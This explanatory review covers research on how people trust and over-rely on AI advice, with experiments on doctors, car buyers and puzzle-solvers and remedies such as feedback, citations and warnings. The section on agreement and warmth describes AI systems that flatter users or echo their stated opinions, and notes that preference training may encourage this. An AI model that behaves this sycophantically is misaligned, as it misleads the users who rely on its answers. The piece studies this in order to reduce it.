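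Participants gave higher ratings when a choice was quick and when it was right. On top of that, they thought the machine more confident:

| Task | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Striped pattern, robot | 54 | 46 |
| Striped pattern, robot with fast and regular responses | 64 | 52 |
| Striped pattern, "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has more people? | 63 | 59 |
| Which emotion does a face show? | 70 | 70 |

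The difference disappeared when the task was reading emotions, which people may not expect machines to do well. To test whether such expectations matter, Colombatto and Fleming showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate, but people still judged the one that had been better to be more confident, by 59 to 55.

In another of the experiments, 52 people looked for the pattern themselves, then saw advice from a person or an equally accurate algorithm. When the advice disagreed with their answer, they changed it 30% of the time. The odds of a change were about four times as high with the algorithm's advice, which is roughly the difference between changing 16% of the time for a person and 43% for the algorithm. In the experiments on AI-written messages, an AI label seldom made people believe a message more, but those messages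 mostly concerned politics or health and came with arguments. Here people saw only an answer to a visual puzzle, without arguments, and they may have expected a machine to be good at such puzzles.

In the advice experiment, Colombatto and Fleming didn't ask participants about confidence, so it doesn't show that people followed the algorithm because it seemed confident. Participants also rated the algorithm as more competent, which would be enough to explain why they followed it. The confidence people imagine an algorithm has may be little more than the trust they already have in it. If so, the taxpayer would be counting the same belief twice if she thought "it is usually right, and it sounds sure as well".

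Some of the cues behind these impressions are more informative in people than in LLMs. A colleague who answers at once probably found the question easy. An LLM's speed can depend on how busy its provider's computers are and how long the answer is, so a quick reply is much weaker evidence that the question was easy for it.

### Agreement and warmth

Agreement from an independent adviser is evidence that she is right. Agreement from an AI that tends to say what its user thinks is much weaker evidence. Suppose an AI gets 90% of tax questions right when asked neutrally. If a user states her opinion first, it goes along with her half of the time and gives its own answer otherwise. The taxpayer is 30% sure that she can amend without a penalty:

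| | AI says she can't | AI says she can |
|---|---|---|
| She asks neutrally | 5% | 79% |
| She first says she thinks she can't | 20% | 79% |

As with the tax-preparation firm's AI, only the answer that the bias favours becomes less informative.

The AI's agreement should also lower her trust in it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI always agrees with its users and an 80% chance that it is independent and right 90% of the time. In cases like hers, an independent AI would say she can't amend 66% of the time, while one that always agrees would say so every time. Hearing it agree should therefore raise the chance that it always agrees from 20% to 27%. Yet Collins and colleagues found that people thought better of a source after it said something they expected. Someone who overlooks the possibility of flattery may therefore come to trust an agreeable AI more, even as its agreement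 becomes weaker evidence about tax.

An AI's compliments are even weaker evidence that its answer is correct than its agreement is. Jones and colleagues found a link between flattery and persuasion, but not from a randomized comparison, and friendliness without facts had little effect in Costello and colleagues' experiment. Friendliness might be more persuasive when people have no strong opinion about a claim or would like it to be true.

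A warm tone is not good evidence that an AI is accurate, because a company can give a friendly manner to a good model or a bad one. A tax-preparation firm, for example, has a commercial reason to do so in either case. People tend to prefer longer answers, and if they also prefer answers that agree with them, training a model on their choices could make it more agreeable without making it more accurate. To measure the harm a warm tone does, an experimenter would have to give people the same right and wrong answers in a warm and a neutral tone, then record separately how much they trusted the AI and how many questions they answered correctly. A taxpayer can reduce the risk that the AI will just agree with her by asking "Is there a penalty for amending a late return?" before she mentions what she thinks.

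## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and what reduces it?

In recent experiments, the share of wrong AI advice that people followed ranged from 14% among dermatologists to 80% among people solving puzzles. Researchers calculate these rates differently, and a low rate doesn't always mean people used the AI well. Several remedies change how much advice people accept, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell right advice from wrong.

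### Why the rate misleads

A user can have a high over-reliance rate even when her main problem is under-reliance. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no tax questions and gets 95 right. A user overrides 12 of its answers, of which 10 were right and 2 were wrong. She has accepted 3 of the AI's 5 errors, so her over-reliance rate is 60%. She has rejected only about 11% of its right answers, but those 10 mistakes outnumber the 3 errors she accepted. She ends up with 87 right answers, the 85 she accepted and the 2 she corrected. If she had accepted everything, her over-reliance rate would have been 100%, but she would have had 95 right answers.

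Whether a remedy such as a warning improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a warning helps a user catch two more of its five errors. The warning still lowers her accuracy if it also makes her reject more than two extra right answers. If the AI were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, a warning that helped her catch the same share of errors (20 of 50) would lower her accuracy only if it made her reject more than 20 extra right answers. General suspicion therefore looks more useful in experiments, where the AI is often wrong about half of the time, than it would be with an AI that is usually right.

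### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) found a great deal of under-reliance among experts. Between June and September 2023, 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The AI was simulated, not an LLM. The researchers made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions and told the dermatologists it was 80% accurate.

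Dermatologists whose first answer was right kept it 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, their final answer was right only 10% of the time. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had adopted all of the AI's ratings.

The scoring explains part of this. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. Suppose a dermatologist rated a malignant lesion 30, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved to 55. They had gone halfway towards the advice but still counted as rejecting it. However, the average weight of advice was about 0.1, so most dermatologists did move very little.

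Dermatologists who said they trusted the AI more accepted more of its right advice and resisted less of its wrong advice. The correlations, calculated from the published test statistics, were about 0.24 and −0.21, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in accepting right advice and 4% in resisting wrong advice. The article gives 24% and 21%, apparently by treating the correlations as shares of variation. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and accepted less of its advice, both right and wrong.

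When dermatologists trusted the AI more, they therefore accepted its advice more often, but there is no sign that they were better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. The extra trust could still have made their diagnoses more accurate, because this AI was right more often than they were. If it had been right less often than they were, the same extra trust would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

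### Accepting more without seeing more

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that varied what people saw. In it, 240 adults in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. Some saw explanations instead, and some saw both.

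| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Right final judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The share of correct final judgments, used here to measure calibrated reliance, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Yet people who saw the most information caught fewer of the AI's errors. Discrimination, the signal-detection measure of how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, was about 0.31 for people who saw only the overall verdict and 0.38 for those who saw everything, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criterion fell from −0.31 to −0.56, which means a stronger tendency to accept the AI's answers whether or not they were right.

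Accuracy rose because the AI was right three times out of four, so the extra advice people accepted was more often right than wrong. Even the best group scored below the 75% people would have got by accepting every verdict. Similar results appear beyond used cars. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

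Showing people the separate verdicts changed what they did only when the verdicts agreed. For those cars, it raised the acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and cut the share of errors that people caught from 38% to 25%. The study was designed so that GPT-5.1 was just as accurate when its separate verdicts disagreed, so agreement didn't make its advice more likely to be right. People had no way of knowing this, and two advisers who reach the same answer from different evidence usually do deserve more trust. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

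Showing disagreement had no effect, perhaps because nobody had told participants what it meant. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't have learned whether to take it as a warning. Outside the experiment, disagreement might well be a sign of error, and ignoring it would then be harmful.

### Wrong advice to doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the physicians got unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

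In a trial that let physicians consult ChatGPT, those offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because both groups could use the AI, the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

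The errors also lowered scores on the cases they appeared in by more than the average loss. If the three accurate pieces of advice worked equally well in both groups, the whole loss came from the other three cases, where the reasoning score must have fallen by about 23 points. If GPT-4o made such errors in one case out of 20 instead of one in two, the average loss would be only about 1 point, though it might be somewhat more because doctors who rarely see an error could become less watchful.

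Radiologists lost much more accuracy in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

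Specialists may be less affected by an LLM's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement.

Trials without planted errors can make following wrong advice look much rarer, because their figures may include cases where the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in 0.6% of observations after seeing an AI's assessment, and in 0.2% they strictly adopted an AI error. Both are percentages of all observations, not just those where the AI was wrong. If an AI errs once in 500 cases and doctors always follow it, they adopt an error in only 0.2% of cases.

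### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

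In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. A later experiment, with 450 people, added a bonus for right answers and immediate feedback for some participants. Everyone in that experiment also answered one puzzle without the AI for comparison.

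| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the AI. In the first experiment, they consulted it just over half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

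The 79.8% probably includes many people who would have been wrong without the AI. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer that the AI gave. If the people who consulted the AI were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, around 54 of every 100 who got wrong advice would have been wrong anyway, and the AI would have misled roughly 26.

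It is also unclear how much of this was surrender. Someone might think carefully about how far to trust ChatGPT and conclude that it gets 95% of such puzzles right. If she sees no reason to doubt a particular answer, she will accept it even when it is wrong. Someone who has stopped thinking would accept it too, so the rate of following wrong advice doesn't show how many people surrendered.

Two other facts fit Shaw and Nave's interpretation better. The wrong answers were easy to check; for example, a 10-cent ball and a bat costing $1 more come to $1.20. Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half of the AI's answers were wrong and their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, rose only from 46% to about 51%.

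People who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, probably because they could solve more of the puzzles themselves.

In another experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people with the time limit who used the AI at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that the time limit made people less selective about which AI answers they followed. A good AI was therefore especially useful to people short of time, because they did badly without it.

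### Rewards and feedback

Of the remedies, the bonus and feedback most clearly improved discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants earned $0.20 and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI, they overrode 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonus or feedback. They also accepted 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. Their discrimination on the signal-detection scale was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3.

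Learning that the AI was often wrong can't explain both changes, because it should also have made people more suspicious of right answers. They seem to have worked harder, since their accuracy on the puzzle they did without AI was 22 points higher than the other group's. People who have solved a puzzle themselves can tell whether the AI's answer is right.

Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The taxpayer already has money at stake but seldom gets such feedback. Trying harder won't help her much if she doesn't know where to look up the rule.

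### Answering before seeing the advice

Someone who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can at least see when the two disagree. This is useful if she knows which questions she is more likely to get right. But working out an answer takes time, and she may then stick to it even when the AI's advice is good.

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study all answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they rejected most of its correct corrections. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether the order caused this. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues is more informative because it tested both orders. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order. But doctors and AI together showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. The trial is good evidence that a second opinion can help, but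 it doesn't show that answering first makes doctors better at spotting the AI's errors.

### Prompts to think again

Designers can also make advice slightly harder to accept, an approach called *cognitive forcing*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied this approach in AI-assisted writing, using methods such as asking people to consider the assumptions behind an AI's plan or to answer "what if" questions about it. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such methods reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

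People who have to stop and think may also reject right answers, so a fall in over-reliance isn't enough to show that a prompt helps. In an experiment that Mishra and colleagues describe, a different kind of prompt, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI, made people rely less on the AI whether or not the AI was right. Such a prompt would probably do more harm than good for the user whose AI gets 95 out of 100 tax questions right.

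A warning can work better if it appears more often on wrong advice than on right advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained in using AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Three LLMs from different model families supplied the ratings.

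The physicians who saw these extras scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Half of the advice was wrong, so the average score over all six cases could have risen either because physicians got better at telling good advice from bad or because they became more cautious about all of it. Still, unlike a general disclaimer, a light that changes from case to case gives them some basis for deciding which advice to doubt.

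Testing with planted errors may also make this method look more effective than it is. Other LLMs can probably recognize a mistake that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise good answer, but they may be worse at recognizing ChatGPT's own errors if they learned from similar texts and share its misconceptions.

### Evidence that people can check

Mishra and colleagues suggest that separate verdicts and explanations didn't help people tell right advice from wrong because they described how the AI reached its answer but added no information about the car. Earlier research they cite found that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether it is explained. By this reasoning, source documents should help more, since a doctor can compare the advice with the guideline it cites.

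In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, three of them still in training. Each physician answered 16 questions and was then shown answers from a system running Meta's Llama-4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each source supported the system's answer, the physicians could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

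The physicians treated an apparently supportive citation as a strong reason to change their minds:

| | Wrong first answer corrected after right advice | Right first answer abandoned after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Apparent support was some evidence that the AI was right. In these disagreements, physicians saw support in 121 of the 171 cases where the AI was right (71%) and in 23 of the 48 where it was wrong (48%), so support was about 1.5 times as likely when the advice was right. If a physician thought the AI had an even chance of being right, finding support should have raised that to 60%. Yet physicians abandoned right answers eight times as often when they saw support as when they didn't.

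This may exaggerate how much the citations themselves swayed physicians. Those who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it in the citations, although Chanda and colleagues had told them to judge its plausibility and its support separately. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 cases.

All the physicians got citations, so the experiment can't show whether the citations helped. It does show that the physicians' own reading of a source was an imperfect check. The taxpayer could likewise be misled by a genuine rule that seems to support the AI's answer but applies only to businesses.

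The form of an explanation may also affect how often people follow wrong advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists diagnosed best and relied on the AI more appropriately when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gives a reader separate claims to check against the scan. An explanation that only looks informative may not help. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to undo the harm from biased AI advice.

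### Training and knowledge of the subject

Planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had taken the 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course. Neither a course nor a general disclaimer identifies which answers are wrong.

Knowledge of the subject is more promising. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones, and the two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the experienced group was better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Used-car buyers who knew more about cars also overrode more of GPT-5.1's errors. But experience takes years to acquire, and it can also lead people to rely on AI too little, as it did among the dermatologists.

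### What checking costs

Checking takes time even when it works. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, which is more time than many doctors have for real patients.

Suppose the taxpayer takes ten minutes to check an answer and catches four out of five errors in the answers she checks. If her AI is right on 95 of 100 questions, checking every answer takes nearly 17 hours and catches four errors, or about four hours per error caught. Suppose the AI, or some other system, can pick out 20 answers that include four of the five errors. Checking only those takes a little over three hours and catches about three errors, or about one hour per error caught. If the system picks the 20 at random, they will include only one error on average,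 and she will again spend about four hours per error caught.
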